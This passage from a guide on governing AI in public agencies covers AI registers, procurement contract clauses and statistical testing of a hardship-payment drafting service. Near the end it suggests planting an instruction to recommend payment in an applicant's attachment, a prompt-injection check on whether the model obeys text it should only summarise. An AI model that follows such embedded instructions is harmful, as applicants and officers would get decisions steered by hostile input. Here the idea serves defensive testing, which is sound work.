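| Decision affected | Grant or refusal of a hardship payment; 10,000 applications a month |
| Supplier | The company that holds the contract |
| Model developer | As stated by the supplier, with the date of its answer |
| Version | Unknown; the supplier's logs record it |
| Information sent | Application form and all attachments |
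| Owner | Head of hardship payments |
| Last test on our own cases | None yet |
| How we found it | Our own purchase |

The "unknown" entry is worth keeping because a blank field looks like an oversight, and people soon ignore it. The owner should be the person who runs the payments, because an IT manager cannot tell whether a summary has left out something important.

General-purpose assistants are hard to record in a register because one licence can cover hundreds of uses. The Digital Transformation Agency lets agencies either register each use separately or treat a tool such as Copilot as one use, managed at the level of its riskiest application. A single entry takes less work. But if officers use the assistant to summarise hardship claims, that use should have its own entry, because an entry for "Copilot" alone would not show that the tool affects payments.

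### Ranking the entries

An agency with a long inventory needs to decide which systems to examine first. The Digital Government Hub handbook ranks a system by how severe the potential harm is and whether the people affected can opt out. It assesses harm by the type of output, the level of oversight, the area of life concerned, how long the effect lasts and whether it can be reversed.

These factors are sensible, but the handbook's examples suggest three different risk levels for the hardship service. Software that builds a profile of a client from the data entered is low-risk, a model that evaluates loan applications for a human officer to decide is medium-risk, and automated distribution of social benefits is high-risk. The service resembles the first two, and comes close to the third if officers sign whatever it drafts. The handbook's rule for doubtful cases is to choose the higher category,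 which is right here.

The problem comes from crediting human oversight before anyone has measured it. The benefits agency would do better to ask first what would happen to the applicant if the output were wrong and nobody noticed, then whether she could avoid or undo the result, and finally how many people are in her position. On that basis, the hardship service comes first. The contractor's health reports come next, even if there are far fewer of them, because a wrong one could cost someone a payment. The "summarise" button ranks with them until the agency knows what officers use it for, and a tool that transcribes staff meetings can wait.

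### What public registers reveal and omit

Several governments publish registers of their AI use, though these may be incomplete. An agency can search them for products it also uses, and an outsider can learn that a system exists.

The Netherlands has the clearest measurement, because its Court of Audit asked agencies directly and compared their answers with the public algorithm register. In its October 2024 report, *Focus on AI in central government*, the court counted 433 AI systems at 70 organisations and found only about 5 per cent of them in the register. The register has grown since, but its total is a poor guide to coverage, because it also includes algorithms that are not AI and nobody publishes a running count of the AI systems missing from it.

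US federal agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses every year, with exceptions that include the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Together, the inventories listed more than 1,700 uses at the end of 2024. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, reviewed the inventories of 20 agencies and found that only five had given comprehensive information for every use they listed. That review predates the current rules, but inventories can also lose information, as when Homeland Security erased entries from its own in 2026.

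Britain's algorithmic transparency records give more detail on each tool, including its supplier, its role in the decision process and its risks. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that the government had published only 33 records by January 2025, nearly a year after making them mandatory for central departments. The requirement covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal directly with the public, so it excludes much of the AI that staff use for office work.

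In mid-2026, the tracker behind the ANU School of Cybernetics' *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI* listed AI transparency statements from 112 of 126 Australian government agencies. Three had yet to publish and 11 were exempt. Coverage would be lower if the total included the 30 further bodies described in *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026), from ADM+S, a research centre on automated decision-making. These bodies might be covered by the requirement, but the researchers could find no statements from them. The Digital Transformation Agency considers them out of scope. The researchers also found the published statements hard to locate and uneven in quality, and a month later the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced a central list of links.

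The larger weakness is that agencies need not list individual uses of AI in their statements. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for AI transparency statements* requires them to describe their types of use, their safeguards and any significant effect on the public. The ANU School of Cybernetics found that many agencies have copied the model statement almost word for word. Some agencies volunteer more. For example, the Department of Social Services expanded its statement in February 2026 to name its tools, including the transcription service Otter AI, according to an AI-written summary in APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services*.

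The Digital Transformation Agency's own statement, archived in the ANU School of Cybernetics' *Digital Transformation Agency*, discloses that AI assesses applications from companies seeking to join a government purchasing panel and makes recommendations to a human decision-maker. The hardship service uses the same arrangement for claimants. The statement claims that the AI makes decisions more consistent and may reduce human bias, but it does not identify the model or give an error rate. The details are kept in an internal register that rejected companies cannot consult.

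## Writing access and notice into the contract

The benefits agency's inventory lists the hardship service's model version as unknown and shows no test on the agency's own cases. Before the agency signed, the supplier would probably have agreed to disclose the version and allow a test, because it wanted the sale. It has less reason to agree now that officers depend on the service, and it can treat each request for a log or a test account as extra work and set its own price.

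The supplier may also be unable to agree to such terms later. If its contract with the model developer gives it no notice of model changes, it cannot promise notice to the agency. It also cannot hand over logs it never kept. An agency already under contract usually gets its next real chance to change the terms at renewal.

### The US clause for language models

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs purchasing contracts that agencies across the US government use. On 28 September 2026 it issued a standard clause for language-model services, GSAR 552.239-7001, effective 19 October. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* explains that GSA issued the clause through a class deviation, a departure from its purchasing regulation that serves as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. Contracting officers, who sign contracts on the government's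 behalf, can also add the clause to existing contracts.

According to Mondaq (2026), the clause applies only if the language model is a "material feature" of what the government is buying and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. A federal version of the hardship service would meet both conditions. The clause automatically drops out of a contract if the supplier uses the model only in internal systems that the government neither buys nor accesses, or if the model is incidental to the product.

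These exclusions could leave out other AI in the benefits agency's inventory. The "summarise" button in the case-management software might count as incidental, although the clause expressly covers AI-enabled document tools. The outside doctors' use of a language model to draft health reports would fall under the exclusion for internal use. The contracting officer can override either exclusion, but will think to do so only if they suspect that the AI is there.

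An earlier version would have covered the doctors. GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required contractors to disclose, within 30 days of winning a contract, every AI system they used to perform it. Industry objected to the draft's breadth. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), an association of companies that sell to the federal government, argued that needlessly burdensome terms would drive companies out of the market and leave the government less secure. GSA published a revised draft on 17 June, received more than 75 comments over the summer and narrowed the text again.

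| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All contracts for AI capabilities | Contracts in which a language model processes government data | Contracts in which the model is a material feature; not internal or incidental use |
| Supply chain | Contractor answers for every company that provides the AI | Separate duties for four kinds of company | Duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
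| Reportable security incidents | All confirmed or suspected incidents | Any incident affecting a company that handles government data | Incidents affecting the contracted model that may affect government data |
| Suspension by the government | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | At any time |

Most of these changes favour suppliers, but the last one favours the government.

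### Testing the service and publishing the result

A right to test lets the benefits agency find out how often the service is wrong on hardship claims, which a supplier's general accuracy figure does not show. The final clause lets the government run automated assessments of the model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and other factors it chooses, FedScoop reports. An agency could also copy two useful details from the March draft, which required the contractor to supply tools for automated tests and covered the system "as deployed and configured for government users". If the benefits agency tested only the underlying model, it would not notice that the supplier's own software had cut an employer's letter.

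Suppliers object most to secret tests. The March draft let the government keep its test cases and methods to itself, and the Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, asked for widely available evaluation methods instead. Its complaint has some merit, because a supplier can't fix a fault it knows nothing about. But a supplier that knows the test cases can tune the service to them, and a good score would then be weak evidence of how the service handles real applications. As a compromise, the June draft required the government to disclose enough for the supplier to fix an alleged fault, according to the law firm PilieroMazza. The benefits agency could do this by giving the supplier the cases that the service failed and replacing them with new ones.

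OMB's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025), usually known as M-25-22, requires federal agencies to use data they have defined themselves when they run independent evaluations. Vendors should have no access to that data, which should be as similar as possible to the data in real use. The contract must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter, and the vendor must provide the access and time to do it. If the vendor runs the tests, the agency must require results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, where practicable.

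Civil-society groups worried more about politics than secrecy. The earlier drafts required contractors to follow "unbiased AI principles", including keeping models free of "ideological dogmas". The final clause instead calls for reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reports that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar at George Washington University, welcomed the change because the old requirement was technically and contractually unworkable. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, supports testing models for bias but says she does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She fears officials could use the phrase to reject suppliers whose content they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the shorter text leaves less room for this, but still some.

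An agency can reduce that risk by writing into the contract what it intends to measure. For the hardship service, it might measure how often drafts leave out evidence that could change the decision, and whether this happens more often for some groups of applicants.

An agency's right to test a system does not include a right to publish the results. Some software licences forbid customers to publish performance results, a restriction called a DeWitt clause after the computer scientist David DeWitt, whose database tests in the 1980s displeased Oracle. The March draft let the government share its results with the supplier but gave no right to publish them. M-25-22 protects only disclosure inside government. The GSA clause overrides a supplier's standard terms where the two conflict, so it would override a ban on testing but might not override a ban on publishing.

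The benefits agency therefore needs an explicit right to publish its own test results and to give them to applicants, courts and auditors. Suppliers will object that the results depend on one customer's settings and that competitors will quote them out of context. The agency can address this concern by sending the supplier the results a few weeks before publication and publishing the supplier's response alongside them.

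### Logs in a usable format

The warehouse worker's case depends on the supplier's log. The final clause requires the model to provide "commercially reasonable means to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability", as MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* quotes it. "Commercially reasonable" lets the supplier argue that a particular record costs too much to keep. An agency that wants a specific record is safer naming it in the tender, where bidders have to include its cost in their price.

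If a service retrieves documents or works through several steps, the clause requires a summary of the steps the service records. The summary need not explain the model's internal reasoning, but it could show which documents the model received. Officials must be able to get it on screen, if the service has a screen, and through a documented API, which lets the agency's own software collect the data automatically. The API must also give access to an administrative audit trail.

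The March draft went further and required "summarized intermediate processing actions and decision points", the reasons the system sent a request to one model instead of another, and links to every source it retrieved, with the relevant excerpts. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) objected to the similar duty in the June draft because an integrator, a company that builds a product around someone else's model, cannot compel the model's developer to disclose intermediate steps. That objection is fair for steps inside the developer's systems, but not for the hardship supplier's own instructions, searches and cuts, which the supplier can record without anyone's permission.

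The final wording has a gap because it requires a summary of only the recorded steps. If the supplier's software shortens a letter without logging the change, the summary can omit it and still comply. The benefits agency should require the supplier to log every time its software shortens or leaves out part of an application, along with the model version and the case number.

Ownership of the logs has also changed. The March draft counted metadata and logs as government data, which the government owned. The final clause leaves them out of the definition of outputs, according to Mondaq. An agency that may need a log for an appeal should therefore secure the right to a copy, in a standard format and for at least as long as people can challenge decisions.

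### Notice of changes

The benefits agency needs to know when the service changes, because test results from June may not hold for a model installed in July. Under the clause described in Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), the contractor must give 30 calendar days' written notice before a material change, such as adding or replacing a language model. If the model developer decides to retire a model, the contractor must tell the agency within five business days of the developer's notice. Emergency changes have separate rules.

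The clause also gives the contractor seven calendar days to report a material change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes outputs less accurate. In the March draft, the seven days ran from when the contractor identified the change, so the notice could arrive after the damage. At the example's illustrative rate of 10,000 applications a month, the service would process about 2,300 in those seven days. A supplier that never tests its updates may not identify a decline. The duty works better with a term that M-25-22 encourages, requiring the vendor to meet performance standards before it installs a new version, or to return to the old one if the new version fails them.

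Suppliers dislike open-ended notice duties because they adjust their products constantly. *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) asked GSA to replace its absolute language on material change with a risk-based standard. The association has a point, since an agency that received a notice for every small update would soon stop reading them. But in the hardship service, the harm came from lowering the limit on attachment length. A risk-based standard could miss that change because it looks minor to an engineer and doesn't replace the model. The contract can settle this with a short list of changes that always require notice: the model and its version, the supplier's instructions, the retrieval settings, the filters and any limit on what the model receives.

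Notice is most useful if the agency has time to act on it. The March draft asked contractors to make reasonable efforts to let the government use the old and new models side by side before the switch, for 30 days if the new version was major and 15 days if it was minor. The benefits agency could use that time to rerun its own test cases on both versions. Under the final clause, when an outside developer retires a model, the contractor must make best efforts to provide access to the successor model.

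### The companies behind the supplier

The benefits agency can use a list of subcontractors to see who receives its applicants' bank statements and whose decisions can change the drafts. The March draft required contractors to give 30 days' notice before bringing in a new company to provide or run the AI. The June draft assigned duties to model developers, operators, integrators and service providers, with a companion clause for each role.

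The Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, called these duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download (PSC, 2026). Such a developer may have no contract with the supplier and may not know that the supplier uses its model. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews suggested instead that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," as quoted by FedScoop. GSA largely adopted this principle. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the final clause defines a subcontractor as a company that furnishes supplies or services in connection with the contract and processes, transmits or handles government data.

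Where the model runs thus largely determines whether its developer has duties under the clause. If the hardship supplier sends each application to the developer's computers, the developer handles government data and takes on duties. If the supplier downloads the same model and runs it itself, the developer may have none. This distinction makes sense for data security, the clause's main subject, but less so for an agency trying to explain a bad draft, because the developer trained the model in both cases. A contract should therefore name the developer and the exact model even where the developer has no duties to the agency.

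Contractors must use "best efforts" to vet their subcontractors, and they remain responsible for compliance even if they do not control the model. Legal 500 notes that contractors may depend on the model's provider for news of changes and security incidents. The benefits agency could ask to see the notice terms in the supplier's contract with the developer, with the prices blacked out. If the developer has not promised to notify the supplier, the agency can rely much less on the supplier's own promise of notice.

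The clause requires contractors to report any security incident that may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data within 72 hours of discovering it, and to send daily updates until they resolve it. They must also report material violations of the clause within 72 hours of learning about them. Contractors would therefore have to report a leak of applicants' bank statements, but a fluent summary that fails to mention a letter is unlikely to count as a security incident.

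The benefits agency needs a separate contract term that requires the supplier to report faults in the outputs, including faults that other customers discover. A supplier may refuse to tell one customer about another's problems, but it can describe the fault without naming the customer. If a housing agency had found in March that the service cut long letters short, a brief notice from the supplier could have kept the warehouse worker from being refused benefits.

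### Suspension and exit

A right to suspend use gives the supplier a stronger reason to answer the agency's questions, though it reveals nothing directly. The final clause lets the government suspend use "at any time", so an agency doesn't have to prove a fault first. That matters because the proof may be in the supplier's logs. Suppliers reasonably worry about losing income over a mistaken suspicion, so the contract should say who pays during a suspension. The agency also needs a way to process applications without the service before it can use the right.

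Ending the contract is harder. The June draft required the agency to give the contractor written notice and a chance to correct the problem before terminating for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final clause limits the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs after such a termination to 25 per cent of the affected order, or $250,000 on a $1 million order.

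When the contract ends, the contractor must help the government move its data to another service in open or standard formats. It must then permanently delete the data, including backups, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise in writing. Deletion protects applicants' privacy, but it can destroy evidence. An applicant who is refused a payment in the contract's last month may appeal after the contractor has deleted the inputs, and the exported data may not include the logs. Before it confirms the deletion, the benefits agency should copy any records it may need for pending or possible appeals.

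### What other governments' terms add

OMB's memo M-26-04, issued in December 2025, tells agencies to ask language-model suppliers for an acceptable-use policy, guidance for users, a way for users to report bad outputs, and a model card or similar document. A model card summarises what a model is for, how its developer tested it and where it performs poorly. Agencies that need more can ask about training, evaluations, built-in controls and changes made by other companies in the supply chain. These documents help an agency decide what to test, but they describe the model in general and cannot show how it handles a hardship application.

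The AI model clauses from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency cover the case that GSA excluded. They let an agency require a supplier to get approval before using AI to deliver services, and to keep records of that use. Such a term would have covered the citations that Deloitte formatted with AI without telling its client, and it would also cover the doctors' reports. A supplier could still break the rule unnoticed, but if the agency found out, it could act on a breach of contract instead of relying on the supplier's own policy.

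The EU's model contractual clauses for buying AI come closest to what a refused applicant needs. A network of public buyers and experts published the current version in March 2025, with a full set for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest. The full set follows the AI Act's requirements on logs, documentation and human oversight, and adds audit rights. It also obliges the supplier to help the public body explain an individual result, including the main factors behind it and what change to the input would have led to a different outcome. A language-model supplier might struggle to identify the main factors reliably, but it could run the application several more times with the employer's letter restored and report the results.

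The clauses are voluntary, and they leave subjects such as payment and liability to the rest of the contract. The GSA clause binds any supplier that accepts a contract containing it. M-25-22 binds federal agencies, which then have to get suppliers to agree to the terms. It has applied to new solicitations and renewals of older contracts since the end of September 2025.

### Skill and bargaining power

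Contract terms are of little use to an agency without staff who can apply them. In a review of how federal agencies buy AI, the Government Accountability Office found problems with their access to technical expertise and with how they gathered lessons from their purchases. It recommended that they collect those lessons and apply them to later purchases. Both problems can make an AI service harder to monitor. An agency can go years without using its right to quarterly tests because no one on its staff knows how to run them. If one agency learns that a supplier's software shortens long letters but doesn't share this, the next buyer may find out only after an applicant has been refused.

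M-25-22 directed GSA to build an online repository where agencies can share contract language and negotiated prices. Only federal executive agencies can use it, which excludes the buyers with the least bargaining power.

GSA negotiates for one of the world's largest customers, and it still gave way on scope, logs and the supply chain. A city of 50,000 people buying a similar service from a large supplier will probably receive standard terms and a short deadline to sign them. It can still ask for things that cost the supplier little. Many model developers already publish retirement dates for their models and let business customers choose a dated version, so the supplier can often tell the city which version it uses and when that version will be retired. The supplier can also cheaply export the city's data and let the city run test cases through an ordinary user account. Custom logs and a right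 to return to an old model cost much more, and a small customer will rarely get them from a large company.

Cities can improve their bargaining position by buying together. The GovAI Coalition, which San José founded in 2023, has brought hundreds of public agencies together around shared templates, including a vendor agreement and a fact sheet for suppliers to complete. A supplier can ignore a questionnaire from one small city more easily than one from hundreds of customers. US cities can also buy technology through some GSA contracts. GSA planned to add its new clause to its main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts on 6 November 2026, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A city that buys this way should confirm in writing that the clause protects its order.

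More demanding terms may also reduce a city's choice of suppliers, because a small company can find the paperwork harder to handle than a large one can. An agency that insists on every protection for every product may end up with only the largest bidders. It would do better to require them all for services such as the hardship one, and to accept standard terms for a tool that transcribes staff meetings.

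If a supplier refuses even the terms that are easy to meet, the city can still save its own copy of everything it sends and receives, and test the service through the same screen its officers use, provided the licence allows it. These records will not show whether the software cut text from a letter. If the city cannot find this out, it should keep the service away from decisions to refuse people money, and use it for work where an officer can easily spot and correct an omission.

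## Testing a service on the agency's own cases before use

The benefits agency should have tested the hardship service on its own cases before any officer saw a draft. It can still run the test, but some of the errors it finds will already have reached applicants.

Suppliers often offer benchmark scores instead of results on the agency's own cases. A benchmark is a set of tasks with known answers that companies use to compare their systems, and the Digital Transformation Agency suggests using industry-standard ones for off-the-shelf products. The scores help an agency choose which services to try, but they can't establish whether a service is fit for hardship claims, because the benchmark tasks differ from that work and a score for the model alone leaves out everything the supplier adds to it.

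Results can vary widely even within one task. The UK's Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute, a research body, built a tool that finds themes in replies to public consultations. In the department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), the tool found 85 per cent of the themes that human researchers had found for one question, and 57 per cent for another.

### Defining the use and drawing the cases

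The agency starts by writing down the use it wants to validate. For example, the service might draft a summary and recommendation for an individual's hardship claim, and an officer would read the draft and the attachments before signing. A good result for this use would not show that the service works for appeals, or when officers read only the summary before signing.

Next it lists the material errors, before anyone has read a draft:

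- leaving out evidence that could change the decision, such as the employer's letter
- giving a wrong amount, date or person
- citing a document or fact that is not in the application
- applying the wrong payment rule
- recommending a result that the evidence does not support

The list of errors does not include clumsy sentences. The agency should count errors that favour refusal separately from those that favour payment, because errors that favour refusal cost an applicant money she may need for food.

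In the example, whose numbers are illustrative, the agency draws 400 closed applications at random from the past year, including any that applicants abandoned. If staff picked "typical" cases, they would probably choose tidy ones, and the measured error rate would be too low. The files should keep their blurred scans and long attachments. If the agency masks names and account numbers for privacy, it should keep each document the same length, or it may miss a fault such as the attachment limit.

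A random sample of 400 cases will contain few unusual ones. If one applicant in 500 lives in a refuge and cannot give an address, the sample has a 45 per cent chance of including no such applicant. The agency therefore adds 100 deliberately chosen difficult cases. It reports the results for these cases separately, because otherwise the overall rate would depend on how many it added.

### Agreeing on the right answers

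Officials should work out the correct result for each test case rather than rely on past decisions, some of which were wrong. Two officials should each read the full application, without seeing a draft or each other's notes, and record the evidence that matters and the correct result. A third official settles disagreements. Where the rules allow either result, the officials record both as correct.

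Suppose the two officials agree on grant or refusal in 360 of the 400 cases, or 90 per cent. If each of them refuses 70 per cent of applications, they would agree 58 per cent of the time by chance (0.7² + 0.3²). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (0.90 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.76

The Department for Transport recommends reporting the raw percentage of agreement alongside kappa, because kappa falls when one answer is much more common than the other. If agreement is low, the agency should clarify its rules first, since no service can score well against answers that the agency's own officials dispute.

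At 20 minutes a case, the two officials need about 270 hours between them. It is much quicker to show people the machine's answer and ask them to correct it, but this can inflate the score. The Department for Transport tried both methods when it tested how well its tool matched themes to individual replies. It used the F1 score, which combines recall (the share of the right themes that the tool found) with precision (the share of the tool's themes that were right):

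F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the right themes are A and C and the tool gives only A, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.67. The tool scored 0.75 when compared with people who had not seen its answers, and 0.93 when compared with researchers who started from its answers and changed what they disagreed with. Some of the gap may come from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The two tests also used different consultations and different ways of drawing up the themes, so the gap cannot be attributed to anchoring alone.

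The same doubt applies to the evaluations of Consult, a similar tool from the Incubator for AI, a UK government team. In 2025 the Department for Work and Pensions tested it on a consultation about disability benefits, to help decide whether to use it on all the replies. According to the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 reviewers checked 87,738 responses. Individual reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73 per cent of responses, giving an F1 score of 0.816. Where two reviewers checked the same response, their F1 score against each other was lower, at 0.710.

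The Incubator for AI concludes that Consult is at least as good as a human process. But the reviewers worked from Consult's answers and took a median of 19 seconds per response, so the result is better evidence that they seldom changed those answers than that they would have reached them on their own. The two scores also came from separate rounds, and policy experts gave more feedback on the themes between the rounds.

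The evaluation's annex reports a weaker first-round result for replies that came through a campaign website. Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 in that round, which had two reviewers, and the reviewers scored only about 0.48 against each other. In a second round with one reviewer, Consult scored about 0.86. The evaluation calls the findings encouraging but does not explain the increase. A buyer who saw only the second-round score would be far too confident in the tool.

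F1 also counts omissions and additions as equally bad. Reviewers of the benefits consultation added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498, so most of Consult's errors were omissions. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports a related weakness in an earlier test on a Scottish consultation. Consult marked a reply as raising something outside the agreed themes 47 times, while the reviewers did so 793 times. For hardship claims, where a missing letter can cost someone a payment, the agency should report omissions separately.

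Neither tool's evaluation tested whether the tool changed officials' policy decisions. The Consult studies used the ranking of themes as a stand-in, and in the benefits consultation themes moved by half a place on average. This is reassuring for a consultation, because errors in individual replies can cancel out in the totals. But an error in one applicant's draft harms that applicant even if the opposite error helps someone else.

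### Keeping the set from the supplier

The agency can hide the answers from the supplier, but it has to send the applications to the service to get drafts back. The contract should forbid the supplier from using those applications to adjust the service. The agency should also prepare a second set of 400 in the same way and send none of it until a fresh test is needed. This doubles the officials' work, but the supplier can't tune the service to cases it has never received. The agency can also rerun the first set when the service changes.

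### Testing the decisions as well as the drafts

The test should follow the path of a real claim, from the agency's case system through the supplier's software to the officer, because a demonstration website may use different settings. Before officers rely on the service, the agency can also run it on incoming claims and store its drafts without showing them to officers, who continue to work as they do now.

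To find out whether the drafts change decisions, the agency can give each old application to two randomly chosen officers, one with the draft and one without, and compare both decisions with the agreed answer. If officers with drafts miss the employer's letter more often than those without, the service makes decisions worse, even though a person signs every one.

The UK Home Office came close to this design when it tested a tool that summarises transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week trials in 2024. Sixty decision-makers used the summaries in the first trial and 45 in the second, with a comparison group of 15 each time. Participants logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. Decision-makers with summaries took 23 minutes less on average to review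 a transcript, a reduction of 32 per cent.

Technical specialists read every summary before the decision-makers did, and removed the 9 per cent that were inaccurate or incomplete. The trial therefore tested the tool together with a specialist check, and its results would not apply to a service without one. The evaluation does not include the total number of summaries, so readers cannot tell how precise the 9 per cent figure is.

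The Home Office put a small sample of the decisions through its usual quality check. A similar proportion passed in both groups, and none of the failures had a recorded link to the tool. The evaluation's summary says the tool "did not appear" to affect quality, but its conclusion says flatly that it did not. The evaluation does not report how many decisions the department checked, and a small sample could easily miss a moderate effect. The two groups also handled different cases, so the comparison cannot show whether a given applicant would have had a different result without the tool's summary.

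The Home Office looked for over-reliance by interviewing 11 users, none of whom felt that the summaries had influenced them. People are poor judges of what influences them, so an experiment with and without the summaries would be stronger evidence. The Home Office acknowledges in its evaluation that its methods rely on self-reporting, and it recommends a larger evaluation after deployment.

Sara Alsherif of the Open Rights Group, which campaigns against the tools, wrote in January 2026 that the Home Office would introduce the summaries that month (*Saving time, risking lives*). On 24 March, a minister asked about the merits of AI in asylum work still cited the time savings from the 2024 trials (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). In June, the Open Rights Group called for published findings and independent review (*AI in Asylum Decisions*, 2026).

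### Setting the pass mark first

The agency should set the pass mark in writing before it sees any results, because almost any figure can look acceptable afterwards. Makinson and colleagues called an F1 score of 0.76 good after citing rules of thumb that ranged from "over 0.7" to "0.8-0.9". The Digital Transformation Agency requires criteria that cover how much error is tolerable and how often people doing similar work make errors.

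The benefits agency therefore measures its officers' error rate first. They summarise the 400 applications themselves, and 20 of the summaries (5.0 per cent) contain a material error. The agency decides to accept an error rate of at most 6 per cent from the service, or 600 faulty drafts a month. To guard against a bad service passing by luck, it requires the whole 95 per cent confidence interval to lie below 6 per cent. A confidence interval is the range of true rates that fit the sample reasonably well. If the agency repeated the test many times with new samples, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true rate.

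### Working out what the results allow

Wilson's formula is a good way to calculate the interval. Here p is the error rate in the sample, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence:

centre = (p + z²/(2n)) / (1 + z²/n)

margin = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The interval is the centre plus or minus the margin. With 24 errors in 400 drafts, p is 0.06, the centre is 0.064 and the margin is 0.024. The table shows this result and three others from the example.

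| Result | Rate | 95% interval | What the agency can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 material errors in 400 random cases | 6.0% | 4.1% to 8.8% | Roughly 410 to 880 faulty drafts a month; the service fails |
| 5 material errors among the 40 applicants who wrote in another language | 12.5% | 5.5% to 26% | There may be a serious problem; test more cases from this group |
| No invented documents in the 300 cases with attachments | 0% | Up to about 1% | There could still be about 100 a month |
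| 12 material errors in the second set of 400, after repairs | 3.0% | 1.7% to 5.2% | The service passes |

The first result fails because the true rate could plausibly be close to 9 per cent, although 6.0 per cent would pass on its own.

A comparison with the officers would not have caught this. Suppose the service and the officers both failed on the same four applications, so that the service alone failed on 20 and the officers alone on 16. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, divides the difference between these two numbers by the square root of their sum: (20 − 16) / √36 = 0.67. A value below 1.96 means luck could explain the difference. The service would therefore have passed if the pass mark were "not significantly worse than current practice", and a smaller test would have made passing even easier.

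The error rate among the 40 applicants is 12.5 per cent, more than twice the 5.3 per cent among the other 360, but the group is so small that the two intervals overlap. The agency can't conclude that the service treats these applicants worse, and it has even less reason to conclude that the treatment is equal. If the agency tested 200 such applicants and the rate stayed the same, their interval would shrink to between 8.6 and 17.8 per cent, entirely above that of the other applicants.

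When a test finds no errors, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a rough upper limit on the true error rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. The limit is about 1 per cent for 300 cases and about 10 per cent for 30, so a supplier that reports "no errors in testing" should say how many cases it tested.

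After the service fails the test, the supplier changes the service's settings and the agency runs the second set. The 3.0 per cent fault rate it finds corresponds to the 300 faulty drafts a month assumed earlier for the service in use. None of these intervals accounts for a biased sample, wrong answers in the set or a later change to the service.

### Running the same application more than once

Drafts can vary from run to run, so a single test may make the service look better or worse than it usually is. The Department for Transport averaged its theme-finding results over five runs for this reason. The benefits agency can do the same if it decides beforehand which run or average counts towards the pass mark.

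Suppose the agency runs the first 400 applications five times and finds between 21 and 27 faulty drafts each time. The total varies little, but the affected applications change from run to run. Across the five runs, 41 applications get a faulty draft at least once, and only 12 get one every time. Those 12 probably have a fixed cause, such as a cut-off attachment, that the supplier can find and repair. For the other 29, whether the draft is faulty depends on chance. The agency should still use 400 as n in Wilson's formula, because five drafts of one application are not five independent cases.

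### Misleading and incomplete applications

Applicants leave out pages and contradict themselves, and a few lie. The agency can build test cases for this by altering real ones, for example by removing a bank statement, making the wage on the form differ from the payslip, or attaching someone else's letter. The right output is often a request for more information, in which case a confident recommendation counts as a material error. The agency can also hide an instruction to recommend payment in an attachment, to check whether the model follows text that it should only summarise.

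Some tests don't require an agreed answer. The Digital Transformation Agency recommends considering metamorphic testing, which checks how an output changes when the input changes in a known way. For example, the recommendation should stay the same if the employer's letter is moved from the first attachment to the last, but it should change if the letter is removed and the claim depends on it. Such a test could have exposed the limit that harmed the warehouse worker, even if nobody knew the limit existed.

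### Languages and groups of applicants

The same method can test for unequal treatment. The agency changes only the applicant's name, or replaces an English letter with a faithful translation, and compares the recommendations. Suppose the recommendations differ in 7 of 100 pairs where only the name was changed. Before concluding that the name was the cause, the agency should run 100 unchanged applications twice. If the recommendation differs between runs for 5 of them, most of the 7 differences may be due to chance.

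Altered cases can't capture all the ways people write, so the agency also needs enough real applications from each group. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) warns that summarising interviews with people whose first language is not English adds a risk of inaccuracy and misinterpretation. The Home Office trial found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but it had too few cases to test every characteristic, so it could not rule out this risk. The department also refused to release its equality assessment of the tool to Foxglove, a campaign group, according to Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*.

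Larger evaluations can provide stronger evidence. Consult scored 0.819 on replies from people who reported a disability or health condition and 0.815 on replies from those who did not, with narrow, overlapping intervals. This is good evidence against a large gap between those two groups, at least as measured by reviewers who had seen the tool's answers. It does not show how the tool handles replies from people who write in a second language. The benefits agency would have to choose its groups based on who applies for hardship payments and test enough cases from each to detect a difference that matters.

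## Recording outputs and reconstructing a decision

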